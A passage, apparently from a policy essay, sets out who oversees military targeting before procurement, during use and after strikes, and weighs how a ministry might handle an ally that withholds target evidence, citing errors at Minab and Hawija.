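| Before the contract | Citizens, groups from likely war zones, technical experts | Set limits and tests, send the purchase back | Test images, known weaknesses |
| During use | Hospitals, schools, aid groups, residents who can report safely | Make an officer check a target again | Current targets, intelligence sources |
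| After a strike | Survivors, bereaved families, witnesses | Demand reasons, appeal, obtain payment | Sources, and weaknesses the supplier has not yet fixed |

At Minab, either the rule about recent images or the school register might have caught the error, without anyone revealing the plan of attack.

The hardest part of this design is handling an ally that supplies the target records but refuses to let the investigator see them. The ministry could then end up in the same position as the Dutch after Hawija. To avoid this, the ministry could make access a condition of joining the operation and refuse to strike any target whose evidence it can't check. That might reduce its influence with the ally, and in a fast-moving war people might also die as a result.
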